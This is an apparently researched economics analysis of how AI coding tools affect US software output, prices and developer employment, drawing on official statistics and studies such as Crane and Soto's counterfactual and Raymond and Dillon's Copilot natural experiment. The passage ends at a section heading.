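| Average change per year | 2003–2022 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | +9.5% | +8.3% |
| Software prices | −1.9% | −0.4% |
| Output per developer (Bessen) | +3.9% | +6.0% |
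| Number of developers (implied) | +5.4% | +2.2% |

Output grew a little more slowly after 2022, so output per developer grew faster only because companies added developers more slowly. AI could explain this if it let companies do more with the staff they had. But companies may also have hired too many people during the pandemic boom and later found more work for them.

The speed-up in productivity may not be real, because growth of 2.2% a year in the number of developers is too slow to add the 400,000 that Bessen counts. If that count is right, output per developer grew by only about 3% a year, slower than before ChatGPT. Bessen calls the recent productivity data "only suggestive".

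Using 2022 as the dividing line also hides a recent recovery. Output grew by 15% in both 2021 and 2022, by about 7% in each of the next two years, and by 11% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 13.8% higher than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. Demand therefore picked up at about the time coding agents spread, as people who expect AI to increase demand would predict. However, software subscriptions count as software investment, so some of the growth may be spending on AI tools.

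### How statisticians measure software output

Statisticians calculate output by dividing spending by a price index. If companies spend 10% more on software and the index falls by 2%, measured output grows by about 12%. If prices actually fell by 6%, output grew by about 17%.

Changes in software prices are hard to measure because each version differs from the last. Fleming (2024), in *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*, explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks publishers how much the new features in a major release cost to develop, then subtracts that cost per copy from the new price. If a $100 program becomes a $110 program with new features that cost $10 a copy to develop, the index shows no change. If AI cuts that cost to $4 a copy and the publisher still charges $110, the index shows a 6% price rise,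 although customers pay the same amount for the same product. The official figures may therefore miss some of the benefit of AI.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis lowers its price measure for packaged software by a further 3.192% a year because the index has historically understated improvements in quality. A fixed adjustment can't reflect a sudden change such as the arrival of coding agents.

Software that companies write for their own use has no price, so statisticians estimate its value from what it cost to make. They multiply the number of people in software occupations by their pay, roughly double the result to cover other costs, and halve it on the assumption that these people spend half their time on new software. This estimate doesn't change if AI lets a bank's developers write twice as much at the same pay, or if an accountant builds a useful tool with an AI agent.

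Several studies find that software prices have fallen faster than the official index shows. Fleming estimates that they fell by 6.4% a year between 2015 and 2021, compared with 2.0% in the official index. Fleming also estimates that real software spending grew by 13.4% a year between 2007 and 2021, compared with 9.0% officially. These estimates cover everything a corporate technology department uses, including cloud computing and open-source software, so Fleming's index and the official one don't measure quite the same thing. Byrne and Corrado, whom Fleming cites, found that prices fell by between 3.5% and 5.5% a year from 1994 to 2014. *Seasonality and Prepackaged Software Price Indexes* found that the price of packaged software sold by retailers fell by 16.8% a year between 1997 and 2003.

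A faster fall in prices raises output and output per developer equally, so it doesn't change the number of developers. The speed of the fall matters much more for estimating how strongly buyers respond to lower prices.

### Does cheaper software explain the growth?

Bessen argues that software output has grown faster than productivity because demand for software is elastic. But output can also grow for reasons unrelated to price. Companies get richer, smartphones and cloud computing create new uses, and regulators ask for more records. These changes increase market size, k, in the employment formula, but they are not evidence about the elasticity, e.

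Dividing the growth in output by the fall in price gives a crude elasticity of about 5 for 2003–2022 and about 20 for 2022–2025. Neither is believable, because even with an elasticity of 5, a 50% productivity gain would multiply the number of engineers by five if engineers were the only cost. The estimate also depends on the price index. For 2007–2021, it is about 4.5 with official prices and about 2 with Fleming's.

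These data are consistent with almost any elasticity. When prices fall by 1.9% a year, an elasticity of 0.5 accounts for about one percentage point of the 9.5% annual growth in output, and an elasticity of 2 accounts for about four, so other causes must explain the rest. If the true elasticity is 0.5, AI will leave fewer engineers employed than there would have been without it, even if market growth keeps increasing their number.

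To measure the elasticity properly, economists would need a price change that wasn't caused by demand, such as a tax that raised software prices in some states but not others. There seems to be no such estimate for software as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor call software highly price elastic but give no number. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) uses a related figure, for how readily users replace one open-source package with another, but found no direct estimate and takes its value of 1.5 from a study of video games. That figure would be little help here, because people can switch between packages without using more software in total.

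Existing customers may buy little more software after a small price cut. *Nonlinear Pricing of Software with Local Demand Inelasticity* gives the example of a company that needs sales software and buys a licence either for every salesperson or for none. If the price falls by 20%, a company that already has the software doesn't hire more salespeople to use it. The extra demand has to come from new customers and new kinds of software.

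### How much software do people still want?

The case for nearly unlimited demand relies mostly on examples. In *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers in the Age of AI Coding*, Rutt imagines a manufacturer with 50 employees that schedules production on a whiteboard and runs the shop floor from spreadsheets. If software cost a tenth as much to develop, the company could afford a program that reads data from its machines, tracks scrap by shift and fills in compliance documents. Rutt, a career builder of software companies, thinks hospitals, law firms, school districts and farm co-operatives have similar unmet needs. New software also creates demand for more software. A company with a customer database soon wants reports, a mobile version and backups.

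These examples make it plausible that demand for software is large at a very low price, but the effect of AI today depends on projects that are already almost worth doing. A 25% productivity gain cuts a project's engineering cost by a fifth, while Rutt's manufacturer needs a cut of nine-tenths.

Some small companies have already started hiring developers. In *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*, Collie (2026), chief executive of a 50-person data consultancy, describes hiring its first software developer in January 2026 and a second in April. Collie says the company could never afford a team of three, but one developer with AI can now do the work of three. Collie expects many similar companies to follow, though only after large software firms have cut their teams. If one of those teams shrinks from 20 to ten, ten small companies would each have to hire one developer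 to offset the loss.

One successful consultancy is weak evidence about the economy, and its threefold gain is well above what most studies measure. National figures don't yet show a surge in in-house software. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025) shows that real investment in it grew by about 8% a year between 2022 and 2024, about the same as in the previous two years. But these figures value in-house software by developers' pay, so they could easily miss a surge. Some optimists also have a stake in the answer, as Willison (2026) points out about GitLab, which sells tools to software teams and whose share price had halved in a year.

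Consumers, however, have limited attention, and the surge in new apps has brought almost no extra use. Rutt admits that the manufacturer may lack software mainly because nobody there can specify it, manage the project or fix it when it breaks. In a hospital, regulation and staff resistance can delay a project however cheap the code is. Rutt calls this the weakest part of the argument, but expects the obstacle to shrink as costs fall, since the manufacturer could then afford a part-time technical employee.

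Schmidt thinks companies lack ideas worth building, which would make the obstacle harder to remove. But many companies have a long list of postponed projects, which doesn't fit that description. Industries that have never had much custom software would be more informative to watch. Rutt suggests construction, agriculture, small-scale manufacturing and local government. If they start to employ developers in large numbers, the unmet demand is real.

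AI can also reduce demand for existing software by doing the same job. Someone who asks a chatbot to rephrase a paragraph no longer needs a paraphrasing program. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, fell from about 113,000 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT, but it shows how quickly people can abandon a product once they have a good substitute.

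### Where the extra money goes

Growth in software spending benefits engineers only if enough of the money reaches them. Malo and colleagues report that packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share that companies build for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. Together with the official spending totals, these shares imply that packaged software received about 60% of the increase in spending.

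A publisher can sell another copy of a program without hiring another engineer. US software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, slightly fewer than the 664,300 in November 2022. Those totals include salespeople and managers and leave out other companies that sell packaged software, but they suggest that sales can grow a lot without much hiring.

### AI in place of paid work

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that companies buy AI instead of labour. Stevens works at Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses. The study uses Ramp's records to follow thousands of companies from 2021 to 2025, comparing what they paid freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, with what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic.

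Stevens grouped companies by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces just before ChatGPT's release, reasoning that heavy users of freelancers had the most to gain from AI. Stevens then compared how each group's spending changed, allowing for permanent differences between companies and for trends that affected all of them. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users had cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the lightest users had, and had raised AI's share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent an extra $0.03 on AI for every $1 they cut from freelance work, and that companies in the middle of the range spent an extra $0.30.

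A company that replaces $100,000 of freelance work would therefore spend between $3,000 and $30,000 on AI. These amounts leave out AI from other suppliers, such as Google and Microsoft, and the cost of any staff who set up and run the AI.

The study probably overstates how much of the drop AI caused. The heaviest users' spending on freelancers was already falling before ChatGPT came out. Companies that spend unusually heavily on freelancers in one quarter also tend to spend less later, even without new technology. Freelancers on these sites write, design and translate as well as program, so the results aren't specific to engineers.

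Most of the money going to AI must have come from somewhere other than freelance marketplaces. Across all the companies, freelance marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while AI's share rose from zero to 2.85%. Even if every dollar taken from freelancers had gone to AI, that money would account for less than a fifth of the AI spending. Stevens accepts that companies may hire more people overall to build and maintain AI systems.

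Upwork's own data give a mixed picture for programmers. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared job postings in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Web development's share of postings fell by 1.98 percentage points, the largest fall of any category, while mobile development's share rose by 2.27 points and software testing's by 0.58. Postings for AI-related projects had budgets about 52% higher than similar postings without AI.

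Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, conclude that there is no simple pattern of substitution. But 43 of the 63 kinds of work they studied did fit one, either losing share on Upwork where people used ChatGPT heavily or gaining share where they used it little. Web development lost share even though it made up only 0.5% of ChatGPT conversations, possibly because people who build websites with AI use specialised coding tools instead. A kind of work can also gain share of Upwork's postings while its number of jobs falls. The value of work on Upwork was 3.6% lower in its latest quarter than a year earlier, and the number of active buyers on Fiverr was down by 21.9%, according to Malo and colleagues.

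AI still costs companies little compared with developers' pay. Anthropic's figures, quoted in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), put the average cost of Claude Code at $150 to $250 per developer a month, while heavy use of agents can cost $500 to $2,000. A company that spends $200 a month on each of its 100 developers pays $240,000 a year, about as much as two developers earn at the US median. At $2,000 a month each, it pays $2.4 million a year, the pay of 18 developers. Spending on AI could then begin to compete with engineers' pay for the same budget, even if AI makes each engineer more productive.

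Total spending on AI can rise even as its price falls. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, weekly use grew from 12 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. About half of the use that OpenRouter classifies is programming. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the price of a given quality of AI on this marketplace fell by about 70% a year, yet total revenue still grew rapidly. As with software, it isn't clear how much of this growth the lower prices caused, since the models also improved and the marketplace attracted new customers.

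### Software built without engineers

Companies can also stop buying software and have their own staff make it. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its own staff could make what they needed with coding agents. Malo and colleagues, who cite the survey, point out that it doesn't show how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked. In a 2026 Stack Overflow survey of people who build in-house software, only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid product. Far more were making small scripts (77.3%) or internal tools for their team (63.0%).

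Malo and colleagues list the costs of buying software and of building it. A buyer pays for the subscription and for connecting it to other systems, and bears the cost of being locked in to the supplier. A builder pays to write, check, run and maintain the software and to move data into it, and bears the cost if it fails. Suppose a subscription costs $20,000 a year, or $60,000 over three years. A replacement costs $50,000 to build and $12,000 a year in upkeep, or $86,000 over the same period. If AI cuts the cost of building to $10,000, the total falls to $46,000 and building becomes cheaper than subscribing. But if upkeep is $20,000 a year, the total is $70,000, and the company should keep the subscription.

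Such a switch doesn't necessarily reduce the demand for engineers. A vendor maintains one program for all its customers. If 50 of them drop the $20,000 subscription, the vendor loses $1 million a year, while the customers together spend $600,000 a year maintaining 50 similar tools. Some of the vendor's $1 million went to sales and profit, so engineers could end up with more work. But they could end up with much less if agents or office staff do the maintenance.

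Narayanan and Kapoor expect that non-engineers won't take over much of the work. They distinguish "vibe coding", in which someone tells an agent what to do and doesn't review the code, from "agentic engineering", in which an engineer supervises the agent and is responsible for the result. In their view, people who predict that AI will let everyone make software confuse the two. They cite recorded sessions in which vibe-coded changes introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of changes written by people alone. The developers had volunteered to be recorded, however, and may not be typical. People made similar predictions about COBOL, but the number of professional programmers still grew. Narayanan and Kapoor think the barrier has always been the skilled judgment needed to make good decisions and take responsibility for them, not the programming language.

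A recent project supports their point about finished products. In October 2026, developers using agents published the Craft suite, 12 programs meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Excel. After 12 days of public development, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code, but the typical program was only 50% ready for real work, according to its own roadmaps.

The argument is much weaker for small tools. If a teacher's homemade gradebook crashes, the teacher can go back to a spreadsheet. Agents are also getting good at building such tools. Malo and colleagues report that, in a test of building web applications from short descriptions, selected recent models scored between 86% and 92% on checks of whether the features worked. The test doesn't cover security or long-term maintenance, which matter far more for a bank's payment system than for a gradebook. Engineers are therefore likely to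 keep most of the work on software that many people depend on. They are likely to get little of the new work on small personal tools, much of which nobody would have paid them to do.

### Product managers and other roles

Engineers at software companies may have to share the work with coworkers in other roles. Product managers decide what a product should do and usually rely on engineers to build it. Malo and colleagues describe how a product team at Lucid, a software company, compared commercial tools for researching customer accounts and then built its own, called Archie. The team still had to deal with code review, security and running costs, and was unsure how much maintenance the tool would need.

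AI makes it easier for people to do tasks from other occupations. Chin and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of work-related ChatGPT messages that involve a particular occupation's tasks. In 43.5% of them, the task belonged to an occupation other than the user's own. This can help engineers as well as hurt them, because an engineer can use AI to study customers or draft a product plan, just as a product manager can use it to write code.

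Rutt expects developers' work to become more like product management if AI becomes able to turn a business need into a working system with little help. Rutt compares this to spreadsheets, which took work from bookkeepers and created jobs for financial analysts, often different people with different training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more time getting computers to do new things, but leave open whether today's engineers will do this work. If a product manager spends most of the week building software with agents, demand for software has created work, but official statistics still count that person as a manager.

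## Has software employment grown or shrunk since 2022?

US software employment has grown since 2022, though much more slowly than before and probably by less than the best-known figure. Bessen counts 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than in late 2022. The average for 2025 was lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* uses the household survey and reports 2.33 million developers in the labour force, of whom 76,000 were unemployed. That leaves 2.25 million with jobs, compared with the roughly 2.2 million in 2022 that Crane and Soto's figures imply. The two numbers may be based on slightly different definitions of a developer, but they suggest that the increase by 2025 was closer to 100,000 than 400,000.

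Bessen's figure compares single months, which are noisier than annual averages. The survey also switches to new population estimates each January without revising earlier years, so these updates can account for part of the difference between two distant months. Some of the increase may be real growth in early 2026, but a total of 2.5 million would be 11% above the 2025 average.

Employers report far fewer developers than households do.

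| Count of US software developers | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey, one month (probably) | February 2026 | 2.5 million |
| Household survey, annual average | 2025 | 2.25 million |
| Employer reports plus the self-employed | 2025 | 1.72 million |
| Employer reports | May 2025 | 1.69 million |

Self-employment explains only about 30,000 of the gap, and job titles probably explain more. Employers reported 186,740 software testers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), but the household survey's estimate was only about 72,000, so many testers may call themselves developers. The employer survey also lags changes in the market because its May 2025 estimate combines answers collected since November 2022.

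The number of full-time programmers fell 17% over the same period, from 422,000 in 2022 to 352,000 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This drop offsets much of the likely increase in developers, and if many programmers were just retitled as developers, the two occupations together hardly grew.

Unemployment among developers was 3.3% in 2025, below the 4.3% for all workers but above the 2.6% for professional workers. The rate for programmers was 2.2% even though their occupation was shrinking, perhaps because those who left found work under another title.

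Developers' pay has roughly kept up with everyone else's. Their average salary rose 11.4%, from $132,930 in May 2022 to $148,100 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while the average for all workers rose 12.7%.

### The official projection

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of developers will grow 10% by 2035, to 1.89 million. Its earlier projection, reported in O*NET's *National Employment Trends*, was 16% growth between 2024 and 2034, to 1.96 million. Expected annual growth has therefore fallen from about 1.5% to about 1%. The ten-year decline the Bureau projects for programmers has also increased, from 6% to 7.3%, according to WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which republishes official figures.

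Even 10% is well above the 3.5% growth the Bureau projects for all jobs. The Bureau expects companies to need developers for AI systems, robots, internet-connected devices and computer security.

This projection provides very little evidence about AI's effect on employment, though people who expect AI to increase employment sometimes cite it. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it assumes technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. It also assumes full employment, so if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, its model would show higher output and the same number of jobs. A gain concentrated in software could change the projection for developers, but the Bureau has no data to estimate one.

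### How many coders would there have been without AI?

Crane and Soto made the most careful attempt to estimate what would have happened to US coders without AI. Coders are concentrated in a few industries. Almost a third work in computer systems design, which includes many software contractors. Those industries might have slowed down after 2022 for reasons other than AI.

To allow for this, Crane and Soto used the same method as for bank tellers, and calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had kept pace with their coworkers:

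counterfactual growth = sum over industries of (share of all coders who work in the industry × growth in the industry's other jobs)

Suppose 60% of coders work in computer services, where the number of other workers grows by 2%, and 40% work in banks, where it grows by 5%. The counterfactual growth is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 5% = 3.2%. If the number of coders actually grows by 1%, something specific to coders has reduced their growth by 2.2 percentage points. The calculation leaves coders out of each industry's growth because a software company that cuts coders also shrinks. Including them would make the counterfactual too low and hide part of the effect.

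The table compares coders' actual growth with the slowdown that remains after this adjustment.

| Industries | Coder growth per year before ChatGPT | Coder growth per year after | Slowdown that industry growth can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +4.9% | +1.0% | 3.2 points |
| At least 10% of workers are coders | +6.1% | −0.1% | 3.6 points |
| Fewer than 10% are coders | +3.9% | +1.9% | 3.0 points |

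Slower industry growth explains only about 0.7 points of the 3.9-point slowdown. All the growth in coder jobs after ChatGPT's release came from industries where coders are a small part of the workforce. This somewhat supports the view that demand is spreading from technology companies to businesses that used to employ few developers, although these industries include banks, which have employed many developers for decades.

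Crane and Soto then converted the slowdown into a number of jobs. There were about 5.7 million coders in November 2022. If growth is 3 percentage points lower for three years, employment ends up about 9%, or roughly 500,000 jobs, lower than it would have been.

If the wider economy had caused the slowdown among coders, the fifth of workers whose jobs are least exposed to AI should have slowed down too. In the same analysis, their growth relative to their industries changed by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. In a version that left out 2022 and 2023, their growth slowed by about 1 point, compared with 4.4 points for coders.

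The trend in coders' average wages did not visibly change in 2022. Falling demand would normally hold pay down, so this is some evidence against a large drop in demand. But average pay can hold up simply because companies have stopped hiring beginners.

Crane and Soto decline to say that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Coder employment kept growing, so companies never created most of the missing jobs. Many people who would have become coders probably found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now use some coding. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that AI creates by making the whole economy more productive. If companies did create fewer jobs because of AI, they may have been expecting productivity gains they hadn't yet seen.

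### Problems with the estimate

The size of the slowdown depends heavily on who counts as a coder. Crane and Soto repeated the analysis with narrower and broader groups, and with 2022 and 2023 left out in case AI's effects began earlier or later than ChatGPT's release.

| Definition of coder | Change in growth after ChatGPT | Same, leaving out 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition | −3.2 points | −4.4 points |
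| Group 25% smaller | −2.8 points | −1.3 points |
| Group 50% smaller | −1.2 points | +1.7 points |
| Group 25% larger | −1.9 points | −5.5 points |
| Main definition without software developers | −4.2 points | −7.0 points |

The result for the group that is 50% smaller is the most relevant to software engineers, because about nine in ten of its members are developers or programmers. The slowdown in this group was only 1.2 points, which is weak statistical evidence of any effect, and it becomes a speed-up when 2022 and 2023 are excluded. The main group's slowdown is larger when developers are left out. Developers therefore seem to have done better than other coders, such as web developers and database administrators, and it would be wrong to assume that most of the 500,000 missing jobs were for developers.

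The industry adjustment may also be too small. In industries where at least 10% of workers are coders, growth in coder employment slowed by 6.2 percentage points, and the adjustment attributes 2.7 of those points to the industries. The adjustment relies on the household survey, in which people often describe their employer's industry imprecisely. Crane and Soto also report payroll figures from a much larger survey of employers. In roughly the same industries, growth in total employment fell by about five points, from around 4% a year before ChatGPT to −1% a year afterwards.

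Coders are only about a quarter of the workers in these industries, so their slowdown alone can't account for a drop that large. Growth in other jobs must have slowed by about 4.5 points. If so, less than two points of the coders' slowdown was specific to them, rather than 3.6. This is only a rough check because the two surveys define the industries differently, but it suggests 500,000 is too high.

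The timing is ambiguous too. On Crane and Soto's chart, the gap between coders and their industries widens significantly only in mid-2024, which would fit companies gradually realising what AI could do. But a statistical test found sudden changes in the trend in October 2017, March 2020 and June 2022, and none after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. GitHub Copilot was already available by June 2022, but few companies would have changed their hiring because of it. Crane and Soto think the test probably merged the end of the pandemic with a later effect of AI. That is plausible, but it means we can't clearly separate the two effects using this data.

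### Job postings and hires

US software job postings have only partly recovered from their fall in 2022 and 2023. On the job site Indeed, postings for software developers fell by more than 50% during those two years and were mostly flat in 2024. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research group, reports that they rose by almost 15% between February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Senior roles accounted for most of the recent increase, and software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

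The recovery began around the time Anthropic released Claude Code. Indeed Hiring Lab calls this "a coincidence that cannot be ignored", but accepts that it doesn't prove agents raised demand. Postings with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026.

At technology companies, by contrast, growth in engineering openings has slowed. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Open engineering roles grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer than in March. Indeed covers all kinds of employers, so postings may now be growing faster outside the technology industry than inside it, which would match where Crane and Soto found growth in coder jobs.

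Hiring has been falling for longer. Rachitsky also uses data from Live Data Technologies, which tracks people's job changes. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the peak in 2022, and the number fell every year in between. The data probably miss many hires, since 113,000 is only 5% of US developers, so the trend is more reliable than the totals.

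Hires can halve without employment falling, because fewer people change jobs in a slow market, so companies have fewer vacancies to refill. If hires fell from 240,000 to 113,000 a year while departures fell from 180,000 to 80,000, employment would still grow by 33,000 a year.

Between January 2024 and late 2026, openings rose by 44% while hires fell by 17%. This is possible because the number of openings on a given day depends on how long each one stays open:

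openings = hires per month × months needed to fill each job

A company that makes 12 hires a month and takes two months to fill each job has 24 openings at any time. If it makes 10 hires a month and takes three and a half months to fill each job, it has 35. For Rachitsky's two figures to be consistent, the average job would have to stay open about 73% longer than before.

Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to hire. But if companies were competing for scarce engineers, we would expect developers' pay to rise faster than other workers' pay, and up to May 2025 it didn't. Companies may instead have become choosier, or left up advertisements for jobs they weren't urgently trying to fill. The gap between openings and hires could also partly reflect companies recruiting more engineers abroad, because TrueUp counts openings around the world while the hiring figures cover only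 the United States.

Technology companies may be planning to hire more people. Their openings for recruiters have risen by nearly 300% since mid-2023, and companies usually expand their recruiting teams when they plan to hire. But those recruiters may be looking for staff other than engineers. Since the start of 2023, openings for product managers have grown by 56%, compared with 43% for engineers.

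### Pandemic hiring and interest rates

The strongest alternative explanation for the slowdown is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Employment at US software publishers grew by almost 15% in 2022, then by only 2% over the next three years, according to *Employment for Information*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. When people returned to shops, restaurants and offices, they spent less online, and advertising revenue fell at Google and Meta.

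Crane and Soto find that employment in coder-intensive industries is now about where its pre-pandemic trend would have put it. On this view, companies did several years of hiring early and then waited for demand to catch up. Once they have corrected the excess, employment should eventually start growing again. If it stays flat instead, it will fall below the old trend, and pandemic hiring will no longer explain why.

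Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive to pay engineers today for a product that won't earn money for several years. According to a Brookings review, Iscenko and Millet found that postings for AI-exposed jobs started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think the timing fits interest rates better than AI.

Economists at the New York Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), which compared US postings for occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Postings for the high-exposure group started to fall behind before ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. If AI were gradually replacing these workers, the gap should have kept growing as the tools improved. But the study covers every exposed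 occupation, so a recovery elsewhere could hide a continuing decline in software.

Crane and Soto's method rules out interest rates and pandemic hiring as explanations only if those affected coders and their coworkers equally, which they may not have. A company short of money can postpone a new product and stop hiring the people who would have built it, while it still needs accountants and support staff for the products it already sells. Companies may also have hired more coders than other staff during the boom, and so had more surplus coders afterwards. In both cases, coder employment would fall relative to other jobs in the same industries even if AI had no effect. Brookings raises the same problem for the whole field of research, because jobs exposed to AI also tend to differ from other jobs in how much companies over-hired for them and how easily people can do them remotely.

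These explanations account best for the collapse in postings in 2022 and 2023, when AI tools could do little more than autocomplete and answer questions. AI is a more plausible cause of the weak growth since 2024, when the gap in Crane and Soto's data widened. But postings on Indeed started to recover in 2025, just as AI agents became useful. That is hard to explain if AI was by then the main thing holding back demand.

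### Taxes and offshoring

A change in US tax law could also have affected coders more than their coworkers. Until 2022, a company could deduct the full cost of research, which usually includes software developers' pay, from its taxable income in the year it spent the money. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. A company that earned $10 million and spent all of it on developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new rule, it could deduct at most $2 million in the first year, so it would have owed tax on at least $8 million it had already spent.

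The tax change could be a serious problem for a small software company, but the evidence of an overall effect is mixed. Crane and Soto cite one study that found the change reduced research spending and another, with more companies over a longer period, that found no reduction in companies' own research. After the industry adjustment, the slowdown was also almost as large outside the industries that do most software research as within them, which suggests that tax was not the main cause. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, which may have contributed to the recovery in postings.

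Offshoring is harder to rule out. If a US bank moves 100 programming jobs to India and keeps its American accountants, coders become a smaller share of its US workforce, as they would if AI had replaced them. Crane and Soto don't measure offshoring, and their method can't distinguish it from replacement by AI. AI could also reduce offshoring, because companies often send routine, clearly specified coding abroad, and agents are good at that kind of work.

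If companies were simply moving jobs out of the United States, demand should be stronger in other countries. Indeed Hiring Lab finds that software's share of all job postings has risen since early 2025 in most of the large economies it compares, but not in Germany or France. In Germany it was still falling in June 2026. The increase was most consistent in English-speaking countries, many of which use AI more. If AI were the main reason for weak demand, one would expect the opposite. But the comparison covers only a few countries, and many of the companies that hire engineers to build AI are in English-speaking ones.

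## Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer engineers?

National figures can't cleanly separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates and pandemic hiring, because all three affected the same occupations at about the same time. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't solves part of this problem, since both face the same interest rates. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and early adopters tend to differ from other firms even before they adopt it.

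*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) shows how large these differences are. It tracks when 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38% of the US programming workforce, bought GitHub Copilot for their staff. The company version went on sale in January 2023, and 62% of the firms had bought it by June 2025. The table compares buyers and non-buyers before the launch.

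| Before Copilot's launch | Firms that later adopted it | Firms that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Average workforce | 10,754 | 4,218 |
| Technical staff as a share of workforce | 14.2% | 10.1% |
| Monthly hires as a share of workforce | 2.80% | 2.15% |
| Growth in software engineers, 2021–2022 | 15.6% | 9.6% |

A simple comparison of these groups before and after ChatGPT's release supports opposite conclusions about AI's effect on demand for engineers, depending on whether it measures hiring or headcount. Relative to other firms, adopters' technical hiring fell by about 10%, while their technical workforce grew by about 7%. Both results probably come from the 2021 boom, when adopters hired unusually fast. Their hiring therefore had further to fall, and most of the people they had hired were still employed there.

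### A natural experiment with software contracts

To isolate the effect of AI, researchers need firms that adopted it at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon found such a reason in the timing of GitHub contract reviews. All the firms in their study already paid GitHub to store and manage their code, a service that doesn't involve AI. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve a new tool before engineers can install it. These people already meet about once a year to review the GitHub contract, so buying Copilot is much easier then than at any other time.

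Raymond and Dillon used the review dates that GitHub had on record in December 2022, a month before companies could buy Copilot. A firm with a review in February 2023 tended to get Copilot sooner than one with a review in November, even if both needed the same number of engineers. Before their reviews, about 4% of the firms without Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after their reviews, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms that had not yet had theirs.

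Firms with early reviews had similar hiring rates and mixes of staff to those with late reviews, but they were larger because GitHub's sales teams had concentrated on the biggest customers at the start of each year. Allowing for different trends by size and industry barely changes the results for total hiring.

### From a 7.6% fall to a 29% fall

A year after their review, firms' monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower than at firms still waiting for a review. "Technical" covers eight kinds of job, including software engineer, tester and cybersecurity engineer.

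The effect of adopting Copilot must be larger than 7.6%, because the review made no difference to most firms' decisions. Some would have bought Copilot anyway, and others still hadn't bought it a year later. Raymond and Dillon therefore divide the change in hiring by the change in adoption:

effect of adopting = effect of review on hiring ÷ effect of review on adoption

Suppose 100 firms each hire 50 engineers a quarter. Their reviews lead 20 of them to adopt Copilot, and total hiring falls by 5%, or 250 engineers. If the other 80 firms hire as many as before, the 20 adopters account for the whole fall, so each hires 12.5 fewer engineers, a cut of 25%.

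The 29% comes from the same calculation with quarterly data and logarithms. In the fourth quarter after the review, hiring was lower by 0.073 log points and adoption was 21.5 percentage points higher:

−0.073 ÷ 0.215 ≈ −0.34, and e^(−0.34) − 1 ≈ −29%.

A firm that made 55 technical hires a quarter would make 39 after adopting Copilot, about 29% fewer. In the monthly data, which produced the 7.6% figure, the fall is about 34%.

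The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% range for the estimated 29% fall runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% estimate is more certain, but its range still runs from almost no fall to a 14% fall.

The calculation also assumes that contract reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. If companies set their hiring budgets at the same time as these reviews, hiring might have fallen anyway. Raymond and Dillon found that the same firms didn't hire fewer accountants after their reviews. The firms also didn't cut hiring in technical jobs that involve little coding, which makes a general hiring freeze unlikely.

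Another check is less convincing. Raymond and Dillon moved each review date back a year, to before Copilot's launch, and found no significant fall in hiring after these earlier dates. But they could follow hiring for only two quarters after the earlier dates, and most of the fall after the real reviews came in the third and fourth quarters. At two quarters, hiring was about 3% lower after the earlier dates and 5% lower after the real ones, and either drop could be due to chance.

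### Fewer hires, but no more departures

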